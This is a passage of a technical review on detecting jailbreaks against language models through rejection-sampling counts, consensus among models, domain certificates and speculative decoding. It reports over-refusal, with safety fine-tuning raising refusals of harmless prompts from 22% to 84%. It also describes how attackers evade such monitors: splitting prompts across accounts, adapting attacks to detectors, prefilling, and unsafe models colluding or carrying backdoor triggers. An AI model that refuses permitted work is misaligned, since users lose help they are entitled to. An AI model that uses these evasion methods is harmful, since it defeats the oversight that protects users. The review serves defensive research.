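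Such a test can show that sample counts changed after an update, but an attack could have begun on the same day. The frozen copy of the base model suggested earlier would help distinguish the two, if the operator also froze the acceptance test. If counts rise on the live system but not on the frozen one, the update caused the increase. If they rise on both, the prompts have changed, and someone has to read some of them to find out whether the new ones are attacks.

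After a major update, the operator may not know what normal traffic looks like. Saha and Ramdas's detector needs no baseline. It compares the data with every possible constant behaviour and raises an alarm only when none of them fits. But it does need a normal period before the change, because it can't distinguish normal traffic from an attack that is already under way at launch and continues at the same rate.

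### Many users, and attackers with many accounts

Monitoring each user separately makes a lone attacker much easier to find, since attacks that make up one in 100,000 prompts across the service may make up half of that person's prompts. But it requires many tests, which makes false alarms more likely. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, notes that ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. With 100,000 innocent users and a 1% chance of ever flagging each one, an operator could expect to wrongly flag up to 1,000 people.

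The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false accusation below 1%, each user's e-value must reach 10 million instead of 100. Suppose at most 0.1% of an innocent user's prompts have three straight rejections, and half of an attacker's prompts are jailbreaks with p = 0.05. Each prompt with three straight rejections then multiplies the e-value by 429, and any other prompt multiplies it by 0.57. Under these assumptions, the correction lengthens the average delay from about three of the attacker's prompts to about eight.

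The correction accounts for false alarms that arise by chance, but the monitor can still flag innocent users whose prompts are difficult. At any practical threshold, it could soon flag a nurse who asks about overdoses all day. An operator could instead compare each user with their own history, but that would miss anyone who attacked from the start.

An attacker can also spread the prompts over many accounts and abandon each before the evidence builds up. The service-wide monitor does not separate prompts by account, so it would still detect attacks that made up 1% of traffic. If attacks made up only one prompt in 100,000, the formula gives a detection delay of more than 30 million prompts, even if all harmless prompts have p = 0.95.

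To catch a smaller attack of this kind, the operator has to link the accounts, for example by payment card or network address, and combine their evidence. As van Meer and Koning note, the product of independent e-values is also an e-value. Three linked accounts with one prompt each, all ending in three straight rejections, would have a combined e-value of 429³, or about 79 million, which passes the corrected threshold. The operator must choose the linking rule before looking at the results, because grouping accounts that already look suspicious would produce high products by selection alone. Innocent people also share networks, so a class of thirty students working on the same sensitive assignment could look like one attacker.

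## Experiments that sample the same prompt repeatedly

The examples in the last two sections used invented acceptance probabilities, mostly 0.8 or 0.95 for an ordinary prompt and 0.05 for an attack. Several experiments have measured how real prompts behave by drawing many responses to each. Most draw a fixed number and record how many are harmful or are refusals. None counts draws up to the first acceptance, but the recorded rates are enough to work out what that count would have been on average. The experiments all use fairly small open models, so the rates may differ for the strongest current systems.

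### Ten samples and a count of refusals

The experiment closest to the proposal is in *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024), which presents a jailbreak detector. The detector first draws ten responses to a prompt and searches each for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". If more than half are refusals, it rejects the prompt. Otherwise it makes small random changes to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, draws ten responses to each of ten altered versions, and measures how sharply the refusal rate changes. It rejects the prompt if the change is large, because refusal rates tend to be less stable for attacks than for harmless prompts. Checking one prompt takes up to 110 responses.

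The experiment tested the detector on two models, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, using 100 harmful requests disguised with six attack methods and 100 harmless requests from a public chatbot site. The false-alarm rate here is the share of harmless requests that ended in a refusal.

| Detector | LLaMA-2: attacks refused | LLaMA-2: false alarms | Vicuna: attacks refused | Vicuna: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
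| Ten-sample refusal check only | 69.8% | 1.2% | 29.6% | 0.8% |
| Both steps, strict threshold | 79.7% | 1.2% | 53.6% | 1.0% |
| Both steps, looser threshold | 88.3% | 2.2% | 74.3% | 3.4% |

Only the first row resembles a sample count. Its figures also include attacks that got past the detector but that the model then refused by itself. Vicuna refused 23.3% of the attacks with no detector, so the ten samples added only about six percentage points. By GPT-4's judgement, just 16% of the attacks on LLaMA-2 worked without a defence, so the model's own refusals probably account for much of the 69.8% reported at about 1% false alarms.

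The gain is small because the check adds few refusals on prompts the model usually answers. If the model refuses a prompt 70% of the time, there is an 85% chance that at least six of ten samples are refusals, and the check raises the user's chance of getting a refusal to 95%. If the model refuses 30% of the time, the check raises that only to 33%. At 10%, it makes practically no difference.

In effect, the check uses an acceptance test that only refusals fail, and it raises an alarm when most samples are refusals. It therefore flags attacks that the model mostly resists and misses the ones that work best. Under a harmlessness test, refusals pass and harmful answers fail, so the sample count is high for the attacks that work best and low for those the model mostly resists.

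AutoDAN, one of the six attacks, illustrates the problem. A different defence, which blocks improbable-looking text, and Vicuna's own refusals together stopped only 1.4% of AutoDAN prompts. Ten responses to such a prompt would therefore seldom include one refusal, let alone six. The full version of Gradient Cuff stopped 49.2% of these prompts, so nearly all of those blocks must have come from the second step.

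More samples of the same prompt didn't help much. Hu and colleagues compared two ways of raising the total from 10 responses to 40. Drawing more responses to each version of the prompt improved detection by 2.6 percentage points, while testing more altered versions improved it by 13.7.

Adapting the attack PAIR to the full detector cut detection on Vicuna from 69.4% to 35.6%. In the other five combinations of attack and model tested, adapting the attack changed detection by about five points or less. These figures give little information about a plain sample count, because the full detector relies heavily on its second step.

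On LLaMA-2, the ten-sample check took only 2.3 times as long as generating a single response, because graphics processors can generate many responses in parallel. An operator who samples in parallel cannot save computation by stopping at the first accepted response, but gets ten results for every prompt instead of one or two.

### How often jailbreaks succeed

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measured harmful responses instead of refusals. They drew 64 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection. Three safety classifiers voted on whether each response was harmful. The last column below shows how many draws rejection sampling would need on average if it accepts refusals and the measured shares of harmful responses are the true rates.

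| Share of the 64 responses that were harmful | Prompts | Mean draws under a harmlessness test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,607 | about 1 |
| Under 5% | 741 | 1.02 to 1.05 |
| 5–10% | 502 | 1.05 to 1.11 |
| 10–20% | 339 | 1.11 to 1.25 |
| 20–40% | 370 | 1.25 to 1.67 |
| 40–60% | 197 | 1.67 to 2.5 |
| 60–80% | 124 | 2.5 to 5 |
| 80% or more, but not all | 115 | 5 to 64 |
| All | 5 | too high to measure |

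Nearly half of the prompts produced a harmful response at least once, but two-thirds of those prompts would average no more than 1.25 draws, the average for an ordinary prompt with p = 0.8. At most 120 of the 5,000 prompts could have a p as low as 0.05, the value used in the earlier examples. Those examples therefore describe an unusually successful attack on this model, and the power figures based on them are too optimistic for typical attacks. By a rough calculation from the table, an alarm after three straight rejections would go off for about 170 of the 5,000 prompts, or 3%.

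The count does better at finding the prompts that most often produce harmful responses. Prompts with a harmful rate of 60% or more make up 5% of the collection, but they would produce nearly 40% of the harmful responses if the model answered every prompt once without a filter. Nobody tuned the prompts in the collection to this model, but an attacker who keeps working on one model would try to find prompts like those at the bottom of the table, which have the highest counts.

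Gupta and colleagues used these rates to select training prompts. They fine-tuned the model on the hardest ones, pairing each with one of the model's own safe responses. On a separate set of WildJailbreak prompts, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11.5% to 2.1%. But the refusal rate on harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks rose from 22% to 84%. Adding such harmless prompts to the training data lowered the refusal rate to 49% but raised attack success to 5.1%.

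After a safety update like this, attacks would be harder to detect under a harmlessness test because the model would refuse more of them. Under a helpfulness test, most harmless prompts with an unusual framing would probably fail on the first draw, so the alarm would flag many innocent users until the operator remeasured the normal range.

### How many samples it takes to measure a rate

A rejection sampler usually stops after one or two draws, which is too few to estimate p(x) for a single prompt. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) give figures for larger samples. They define risk as the probability that a response will be unsafe, given the prompt and the part of the response written so far. To estimate it, they let the model write the first few tokens, draw 16 independent continuations, and take the share that a judge labels unsafe. With no tokens written, the risk would be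 1 − p(x) under a harmlessness test.

The experiments compared smaller samples with a reference sample of 128, using Qwen3-8B's responses after the first ten tokens. A "changed decision" means that the smaller sample classified a case as safe when the reference classified it as unsafe, or vice versa.

| Continuations | Typical error in the estimated risk | Changed decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.101 | 5.6% |
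| 16 | 0.071 | 3.6% |
| 32 | 0.046 | 2.8% |
| 64 | 0.025 | 0.8% |

If the true risk is c, the typical error of an estimate from n samples is √(c(1 − c)/n). For c = 0.5 and n = 16, the error is 0.125. The measured error is much smaller, so most risks were closer to 0 or 1. The first ten tokens often determine whether the model refuses, so it would take more samples to estimate a rate for the whole prompt equally well before the model has written anything.

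The table probably understates the errors for the larger samples. The errors shrink almost exactly as they would if each smaller sample were a subset of the same 128 samples. If so, 64 fresh samples would give an error of about 0.038 instead of 0.025. For 16 samples, the error would rise only from 0.071 to about 0.076.

An operator can therefore sort most cases into safe and unsafe with sixteen samples, but that is too few to distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, because the most likely result in both cases is no unsafe responses.

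### What the judge does to the alarm

The accuracy of an estimate from many samples depends on the accuracy of the judge that labels them. Huang and colleagues compared their trained judge, CalibEval, with three general models on responses from the PKU safety dataset. The first two columns below give the measured error rates. The last two give the results of the earlier formula for the observed acceptance rate when applied to an alarm after three straight rejections, assuming the judge's errors are independent across draws.

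| Judge | Safe responses wrongly flagged | Unsafe responses missed | False alarms, p = 0.8 | Power, p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.0% | 3.6% | 20% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 41.4% | 0.4% | 15% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.2% | 0.6% | 13% | 90% |
| CalibEval | 5.8% | 5.6% | 1.3% | 73% |

A perfect judge would give 0.8% and 86%. With any of the general models, the three-rejection alarm would flag at least one ordinary prompt in eight, which would make it unusable for most purposes.

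A strict judge can still be useful. If the operator waits for seven rejections with GPT-5 instead of three, the false-alarm rate falls to 1.2% and the power is still 79%, slightly better than CalibEval's 73%. The power stays high because GPT-5 misses so few unsafe responses. However, GPT-5 took 2,148 seconds to judge 1,000 responses, compared with 4.9 for CalibEval, and an ordinary prompt would need 2.1 draws on average instead of 1.3.

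The independence assumption probably makes the strict judges look better than they are. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer about medication is likely to flag the next one too, so waiting for more rejections does not remove the error. The comparison may also favour CalibEval because it treats the dataset's labels as correct. A general model that applied a stricter standard than the dataset's labellers would appear to make many mistakes.

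### Predicting the rate instead of sampling

Huang and colleagues drew the continuations mainly to train a second model, ProbGuard, to predict the risk without sampling continuations. At each of the first ten or so steps of a response, ProbGuard receives the 50 most likely tokens and their probabilities, so its input covers likely alternatives as well as what the model wrote. If the response began with "Sure" but "Sorry" was nearly as likely, ProbGuard can take that into account.

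On the same Qwen3-8B cases, the mean squared difference between ProbGuard's predictions and the 16-sample estimates was 0.0141, compared with 0.1151 for the best existing method. Sampling error in the 16-sample estimates accounts for about 0.0058 of ProbGuard's figure, which leaves 0.0083 for the predictor. On these prompts, ProbGuard is therefore about as accurate as an estimate from eleven complete continuations, but it uses only ten tokens and one pass through a second model.

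If that holds more widely, an operator could estimate how hard a prompt is without drawing the samples. This would remove one of the main objections to measuring p(x) on every prompt. It would also provide the prediction that the calibration monitor in the previous section needs to compare with the actual sample count.

ProbGuard also worked as a filter, stopping responses whose predicted risk was too high after ten steps. Across six jailbreak methods and two sets of harmful requests, it reduced the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B from 24–62% to at most 1%. The attack results do not include a false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, which an operator would need before using the filter on real users.

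The predictor was less accurate on a harder dataset, S-Eval, where the squared difference was 0.056 for Qwen3-8B and 0.069 for Llama 3. The training and test prompts were different but came from the same three collections, so the results don't show how well ProbGuard would do after a distribution shift. A learned predictor is most likely to fail on unfamiliar inputs, which are the ones the alarm is meant to detect. Real samples don't have this weakness, though the judge that labels them may. A sensible design would use the predictor on all traffic and draw real samples for a small random share. If the predictions began to differ from the sampled results, that would itself be a sign of a shift.

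### Ordinary prompts differ too

The earlier calculations showed that false alarms depend heavily on how much p(x) varies among harmless prompts. None of these experiments measures that variation directly, but *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2026) provides indirect evidence. It studies how to divide a fixed number of samples among several prompts under best-of-n sampling.

An example with two prompts illustrates the problem. One prompt gets a good response 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. If a budget of 50 samples is split evenly, the expected number of prompts with a good response is 1.72. Drawing ten samples for each prompt and then using the other 30 on whichever still lacks a good response raises this to 1.87. Rejection sampling automatically shifts even more samples to the hard prompt. If it starts with the easy prompt and uses all the remaining samples on the hard one, the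 expected number is about 1.92.

Their method for graded rewards works similarly. It takes a batch of five prompts with an average budget of 120 samples each, uses 90 per prompt to estimate how the rewards are distributed, and then gives the remaining 150 samples to the prompts likely to gain most. On general instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark, in 76 to 100% of the batches, depending on the models, it did better than an equal split more than half of the time. It performed about as well as an equal split whose budget was at least 20% larger.

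The method had a modest advantage, beating the equal split in 54 to 62% of the repeated runs in a typical batch. But on prompts from a safety dataset, with one combination of language model and reward model, it won more than half of the runs in only 38% of the batches.

These results suggest that everyday prompts differ in how much sampling they need, but part of the gain could come from luck. A prompt that happens to get only mediocre responses in 90 draws benefits from more draws, even if it is no harder than the others. Raman and colleagues' reward plots are more direct evidence, because their shapes differ visibly between prompts. They still don't provide a distribution of p(x), since a graded reward has no pass mark. An operator would have to choose an acceptance test and measure how p(x) varies on real traffic.

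### Disagreement is a different signal

Some detectors look at whether the sampled responses agree with each other, without asking whether each is acceptable. If a model is torn between refusing and complying, its responses will vary. Suppose a response is harmful with probability h. Two random responses then differ in this respect with probability 2h(1 − h), which is highest at h = 0.5 and falls back towards zero as the attack becomes reliable. The mean sample count, 1/(1 − h), keeps rising:

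| Chance that a response is harmful | Chance that two responses disagree | Mean draws |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 18% | 10 |
| 99% | 2% | 100 |

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of four attempts at autonomous research by AI, describes a project that tried to detect jailbreaks with semantic entropy, which measures how widely a set of answers varies in meaning. When detection failed, the project turned to explaining why, with the hypothesis that in more than 80% of the missed attacks, the answers were mostly duplicates with no more than two distinct meanings. The project plan also listed false alarms as a risk, since a difficult but harmless question can produce varied answers.

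Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, observed the second error in practice. A simplified detector they tested, based on inconsistency between responses, caught more harmful cases than one based on word frequencies but also raised many false alarms. The problem was worse for models with stronger safety training, which produced so few harmful responses that ordinary variation among harmless ones accounted for most of the inconsistency.

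### What a few samples cannot show

Luo and Gowda mainly asked how many responses an auditor should draw per prompt. They drew one to five responses from each of four small models to each request in JailbreakBench, a test set for jailbreak research. They counted a request as a success for the attacker if any response to it was harmful. The number of successes rose with every increase in sampling, but most of the rise came early, and they recommend about three responses as a practical compromise.

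The evidence for that recommendation is thin. Simple rules labeled responses as harmful or not by checking for refusals and for harmful or instruction-like text. Sampling three responses per request produced 16 successes on distilgpt2, the weakest model, and four on Gemma. No request was sampled more than five times, so "most of the harm" means most of the harm that five responses can reveal.

Results differ with much larger samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful response when the model answered each request once at temperature 0 and when it answered each 10,000 times at temperature 1.

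| Model | One response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but beyond about 1,000 samples, it gave harmful responses to more requests than Qwen2.5-7B.

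Such large samples need a very accurate judge. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000, about 63% of prompts that produced only safe responses would get at least one flag in 10,000 draws. Only 17.9% of the requests to Olmo got any flag, which suggests that the judge wrongly flagged fewer than one in 10,000 of Olmo's safe responses. Judge errors could still explain part of the other models' figures.

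A sample count cannot detect harmful responses as rare as one in 10,000. At that rate, the mean count is 1.0001, and an operator would need about 30,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing even one. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, a prompt with no harmful responses in 64 draws could still have a harmful rate of up to about 4.6%, at 95% confidence.

This is less of a problem for rejection sampling itself, because the acceptance test will usually discard the rare harmful response. But it is dangerous to treat a low count as proof that a prompt is safe. An operator who turned off the acceptance test for requests with a long record of first-draw acceptances would expose users to failures too rare to have appeared in that record. With a million such requests a day and a harmful rate of one in 10,000, users would receive about a hundred harmful responses a day.

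The same study uses importance sampling to estimate these rates with less computation than drawing tens of thousands of responses would take. This method draws from a different model that fails more often, then corrects for the difference. The researchers make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activity away from refusal. If a harmful response is a thousand times likelier under the unsafe version than under the original, it counts as one-thousandth of a harmful response. Adding up these fractions and dividing by the total number of draws gives an unbiased estimate of the original model's rate.

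The method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. It is practical for testing before release but would be hard to use on live traffic, because 500 extra responses per prompt is far more than rejection sampling normally needs.

A low estimate for one prompt is also weak evidence about similar prompts. When the researchers reworded requests without trying to attack the model, the probability of a harmful response sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. An operator would therefore have to measure the rate separately for each wording.

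## Experiments with systems that reject and retry

Some systems reject and retry as part of their normal operation, so an operator could log how often they reject without drawing extra samples. VALID, which keeps a chatbot on its assigned subject, is the closest to the proposal. It draws whole responses, up to a maximum number, and its experiments compare familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones. The next closest is a defence that becomes more cautious when two models disagree about tokens. Its experiments use real jailbreaks, but it counts tokens instead of responses. Consensus sampling, which favours answers that several models would have been likely to write, is the least close because its experiments do not compare harmless prompts with dangerous ones.

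### A small model that knows one subject

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, designed VALID for services such as a health chatbot that should not help with tax fraud. It pairs the base model with a much smaller guide model, which its developers train only on text about the chatbot's subject. For a prompt x, VALID works as follows:

1. Draw a response y from the base model.
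2. Compute L(y|x), the probability that the base model writes y after this prompt, and G(y), the probability that the guide model writes y without seeing the prompt.
3. Accept y if log₂(L(y|x)/G(y)) ≤ kn, where n is the number of tokens in y and k is a threshold the operator sets.
4. Otherwise draw again, and abstain after T rejections.

Suppose the base model gives each token of a response a probability of 0.1. If the response is on topic, the guide model might give each token 0.05, a ratio of 2, or one bit per token. If the response is off topic, the guide model might give each token 0.01, a ratio of 10, or 3.3 bits per token. With k = 2, VALID accepts the on-topic response and rejects the off-topic one.

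This rule comes with a guarantee, which Emde and colleagues call a certificate. For every possible prompt, VALID returns y with probability at most

T · 2ᵏⁿ · G(y).

On each draw, the base model generates y with probability L(y|x), and the test rejects y if that probability exceeds 2ᵏⁿG(y). So the chance that a draw produces y and passes is at most 2ᵏⁿG(y). Since there are at most T draws, the system outputs y with probability at most T · 2ᵏⁿG(y). This bound doesn't depend on the prompt, so no jailbreak can exceed it.

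For the off-topic response above, with 20 tokens and one draw, the limit is about 10⁻²⁸. Even the on-topic response has a probability of only 10⁻²⁰, because any particular wording of a long answer is unlikely. The certificate covers only one text at a time, and there are so many off-topic texts that their probabilities could still add up to a large total. Emde and colleagues note that calculating this total is intractable.

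They also derive the average number of draws. If each draw fails with probability φ, the system makes draw number t only when the previous t − 1 have failed, which happens with probability φᵗ⁻¹. Adding these up for t = 1 to T gives

(1 − φᵀ)/(1 − φ).

This is the earlier 1/p with a cap.

### On-topic and off-topic requests

The experiments cover three subjects:

| Subject | Base model | Guide model's parameters | Off-topic text |
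|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2B | 34 million | Film reviews, the Bible and others |
| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2B | 109 million | Other newsgroups, plus the texts above |
| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million | General-knowledge questions |

With k set so that VALID rejected 10% of on-topic texts, 95% of the off-topic texts had certificates below 10⁻¹⁰ on every subject. On medical questions, the threshold that best separated the two groups rejected 99% of off-topic answers and 1% of on-topic ones. If every prompt had those rates, a system capped at five draws would average 1.01 for a medical question and 4.9 for an off-topic one.

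This is good evidence that a change of subject can raise the sample count, at least when the acceptance test checks the subject. But the change was large, and Emde and colleagues also removed off-topic answers that could have belonged to a medical conversation, such as "10 million people every year", and focused on answers of at least ten tokens. Real traffic would include many more borderline cases. The off-topic questions were also harmless, so a high count would show that people were using the chatbot for something else, but not that anyone was attacking it.

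Most of the experiments allowed only one draw. When Emde and colleagues raised the cap to five, the share of on-topic medical prompts that ended in abstention fell by only about half over a wide range of thresholds. If a single draw failed for 10% of on-topic prompts, and every prompt had the same chance of failure, only one in 100,000 would fail five times in a row. A fall to just 5% would mean that the failures are concentrated on certain prompts, as they would be if about one prompt in twenty failed every time. An alarm after five straight rejections would then flag 5% of legitimate medical questions. This result is more direct evidence that ordinary prompts vary widely in p(x) than the best-of-n experiments provided.

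A stricter certificate also raises the normal sample count, because the test rejects more good answers. On PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, the unfiltered model scored 73.4%. When Emde and colleagues counted only correct answers that passed the test, the score was 66.7% with certificates of at most 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with certificates of at most 10⁻¹⁰.

### How an attacker could respond

Someone attacking an unfiltered model tries to make a forbidden response as likely as possible. Against VALID, this can get the response rejected. Emde and colleagues give the example of the response "The cow drinks milk", which is fairly likely after "What does a cow drink?", less likely after "Which animal drinks milk?", and almost certain after an instruction to repeat the sentence. G(y) is the same in all three cases, so if VALID rejects the response after the first question, it must also reject it after the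 instruction to repeat it, but it might accept it after the second question. The attacker therefore has to make the response less likely, until L(y|x) is just under the limit. This is hard without access to the guide model.

The argument establishes a limit on how often an attacker can get a particular text, but it does not guarantee that a failed attempt raises the count. If the forbidden text is rare, the base model usually writes something else. If those other responses are also off-topic, VALID rejects them and the count goes up. If they are on-topic, the first draw usually passes, and the attacker can try again without raising the count. None of the experiments includes a jailbreak, so they do not show which case is more common.

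VALID also has weaknesses that changing the threshold would not fix. Because the guide model is not given the prompt, it may accept a tax chatbot's answer of "Once a year" to the question "How often should I shower?" It is also too weak to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. If a jailbreak gets a health chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose, the answer is still on topic, so it could easily pass on the first draw.

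### Agreement among several models

VALID compares the base model with a guide that its developers trust. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) considers an operator who has several models and believes that at least s are safe, but does not know which. The paper mainly addresses harm that is invisible in the output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary picture.

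Their algorithm picks a model at random, draws a response from it, and asks every model how likely it was to produce that response. It accepts the response with probability

(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all the probabilities).

With three models, two of them safe, the algorithm accepts a response 90% of the time (4.5/5) if the models' probabilities for it are 4, 5 and 6 in a million. If the probabilities are 1, 1 and 298 in a million, it accepts the response only 1% of the time, because one model was far more likely to write it than the other two. After R rejections, the algorithm abstains.

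Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, where R is the maximum number of draws. Raising R therefore weakens the guarantee. If each draw passes with probability Z, the algorithm abstains with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ, so the number of draws follows the same geometric distribution as in ordinary rejection sampling.

Z depends on how much the models overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all possible responses, of the smaller of their two probabilities. It is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that never give the same response. With three models, two of them safe, Z is at least half the overlap of the safe pair. With R = 10, the algorithm therefore abstains at most 35% of the time if that overlap is 0.2, and at most 90% of the time if it is 0.02.

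### Danger or disagreement?

In an experiment with the image model Janus-Pro-7B, two of the three sources were ordinary copies of the model, and the third hid a fictitious credit card number in each picture. For 30 harmless prompts, such as "a lighthouse during a storm", the algorithm abstained 37% of the time with R = 1, 23% with R = 2, 10% with R = 3, and never with R = 4. It never returned a picture with a hidden number, but with only 30 prompts, the true rate could be as high as 12%.

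These figures are close to what the formula predicts. The dishonest source gave ordinary pictures a probability of zero, so the algorithm accepted them only three-quarters of the time. It almost never accepted the dishonest source's own pictures. Overall, it should reject half the draws, which gives abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%. If the third source had been honest, the algorithm would have accepted every draw. The rejections were therefore a sign of a bad model, although nothing was wrong with the prompts.

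If the third model misbehaved only after a secret trigger phrase, the average count would rise from 1 to 2 on prompts containing the phrase. Such a hidden trigger is called a backdoor, and Kalai and colleagues think their method suits backdoors better than jailbreaks, since some jailbreaks work on many models at once. A simplified case shows what that does to the count. Suppose each of three models always gives the same refusal unless a jailbreak works on it, in which case it always gives the same harmful answer. With s = 2 and no cap:

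| Models the jailbreak works on | Chance that a draw passes | Mean draws | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | Refusal |
| 1 | 50% | 2 | Refusal |
| 2 | 50% | 2 | Harmful answer |
| 3 | 100% | 1 | Harmful answer |

The count is highest when the models disagree. When they agree, it does not show whether the attack failed on every model or succeeded on every model.

Harmless models also disagree, and they disagree more on longer responses. In a synthetic test, Kalai and colleagues used two safe sources of random bits, one producing ones 50% of the time and the other 52%. The two sources overlap by about 87% for 64-bit strings, the length used in the test, but would overlap by only about 11% for 6,400-bit strings. The researchers warn that ordinary language models may overlap very little, though they expect more overlap for short, tightly specified answers such as chemical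 formulas. A request for a poem would then cause far more abstentions than a yes-or-no question, regardless of how dangerous either was. An operator would need at least a separate baseline for each type of request.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) presents a variant, reliable consensus sampling, that never abstains. If all R draws are rejected, it shortlists those with the highest acceptance probabilities and returns the one with the highest total probability, counting only the models that rate it most likely. In the paper's experiments, the original algorithm abstained in 72% of cases when unsafe models were in the minority and 83% when they colluded. The unsafe models were simulated by altering their probabilities, so these rates do not predict how real models would behave. But the collusion result shows that a few unsafe models can collude to increase the number of rejections.

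When a minority of the models are unsafe, the variant's reported "safe rate" is 83%, compared with 20% for the original. This rate is the share of all cases in which a safe model wrote the final answer, so every abstention counts against the original. When the original did answer, a safe model wrote about 72% of the responses, so the improvement in the answers is much smaller. An operator who uses the variant should log every time it runs out of draws, because this happens as often as the original would have abstained, but the user still receives an answer.

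### Accepting one token at a time

Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a language model, also involves accepting and rejecting. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. A small draft model proposes a few tokens, typically about five, and the large model computes its own probabilities for them in a single pass. If the draft model gave a token probability d and the large model gives it probability b, the system accepts the token with probability min(1, b/d). At the first rejection, it discards the remaining proposals and draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the draft model did. The resulting text has exactly the same distribution as text from the large model alone.

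Suppose the draft model would begin a response with "Sure" 70% of the time and "Sorry" 30%, while the large model would use "Sure" 20% of the time and "Sorry" 80%. The system accepts every "Sorry" and, on average, two of every seven "Sure" proposals, so half of all proposals pass. It replaces each rejected "Sure" with "Sorry", so the final output matches the large model's probabilities. In general, the chance that a token passes equals the overlap between the two models' probability distributions at that position.

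Unlike the token-level checks with backtracking described earlier, speculative decoding does not test whether the text is acceptable. *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding* (2026) studies prompts designed to lower the acceptance rate only to slow the system down, and notes that a poorly matched pair of models can have a low rate without any attack.

The meaning of a low acceptance rate also depends on which model is safer, and that is usually the large one. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B resisted 89.5% of jailbreak prompts and its draft model, Qwen3-0.6B, resisted 19.5%. With a pair like this, many rejections at the start of a response could mean that the attack worked on the draft model but not on the large one. If the draft model is safer, the same pattern could mean that the attack is working on the large model.

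### Switching to a safer mode

In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) use a draft model that is safer than the large one. They trained TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, to go back to refusing even after starting a harmful response. They then used it as the draft model for Llama 2 and for Vicuna, which has weaker safety training.

The system starts in a mode that favours tokens both models rate highly. For every seven tokens, it computes the match ratio, the share that the small model proposed and the combined system accepted. If the ratio is below a threshold, initially 0.6, the system switches to a safer mode, which considers all tokens that either model rates highly and gives the small model more weight. At the initial threshold, four or fewer matches out of seven trigger the switch. (The pseudo-code in the paper's appendix has the switch the wrong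 way round.) The threshold falls by 0.1 after every seven tokens without a change of mode, because the two models become more alike as a response gets longer. It reaches zero after 42 tokens, so a response that turns harmful later is unlikely to trigger the switch.

The evidence for the signal is a plot comparing average match ratios on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with those on a set of harmful requests. Wang and colleagues use these requests for prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. The ratios differ clearly, most of all in the first few groups of tokens.

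The comparison changes both the topic and the attack. Arithmetic has a predictable style and often only one sensible next token, so two models' predictions would probably be more similar on it than on most text. The gap might be much smaller if harmful requests were compared with harmless ones about the same subjects, or with a short story. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to hold the topic fixed and vary only the attack.

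The plot also shows averages, but an alarm has to work on individual prompts. Suppose, for illustration, that each token matches independently, with probability 0.8 for harmless prompts and 0.4 for attacks. The first seven tokens would then trigger the safer mode for 90% of attacks but also for 15% of harmless prompts. Rerunning a prompt would not help, because the tests used the most likely token at each step, so the ratio would be the same.

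The complete system did reduce harm. The table shows its results against prefilled openings of 20 tokens, along with its scores on GSM8K.

| Large model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with defence | GSM8K score, no defence | GSM8K score, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 34.2% | 5.8% | 15.9% | 13.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | 32.4% | 5.5% | 32.3% | 26.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 68.8% | 10.3% | 24.6% | 22.4% |

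A test on XSTest, a set of harmless questions on sensitive subjects, partly answers the objection about topic. Llama-2-7B wrongly refused 20.0% of the questions without the defence and 20.8% with it. But the system may have switched modes for many more of them and still answered, so the match ratio's false-alarm rate cannot be calculated without the number of switches. The small model also influences every token in both modes, so the switch does not account for all of the drop in attack success.

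### When a speed setting changes the signal

The match ratio depends on the system's settings as well as on the prompt. When Wang and colleagues raised the small model's weight in the normal mode from 0.4 to 0.6, attack success rose from 5.5% to 8.2%. They suggest that the extra weight made the combined system agree with the small model more often, which raised the match ratio for some harmful requests and kept the system out of the safer mode.

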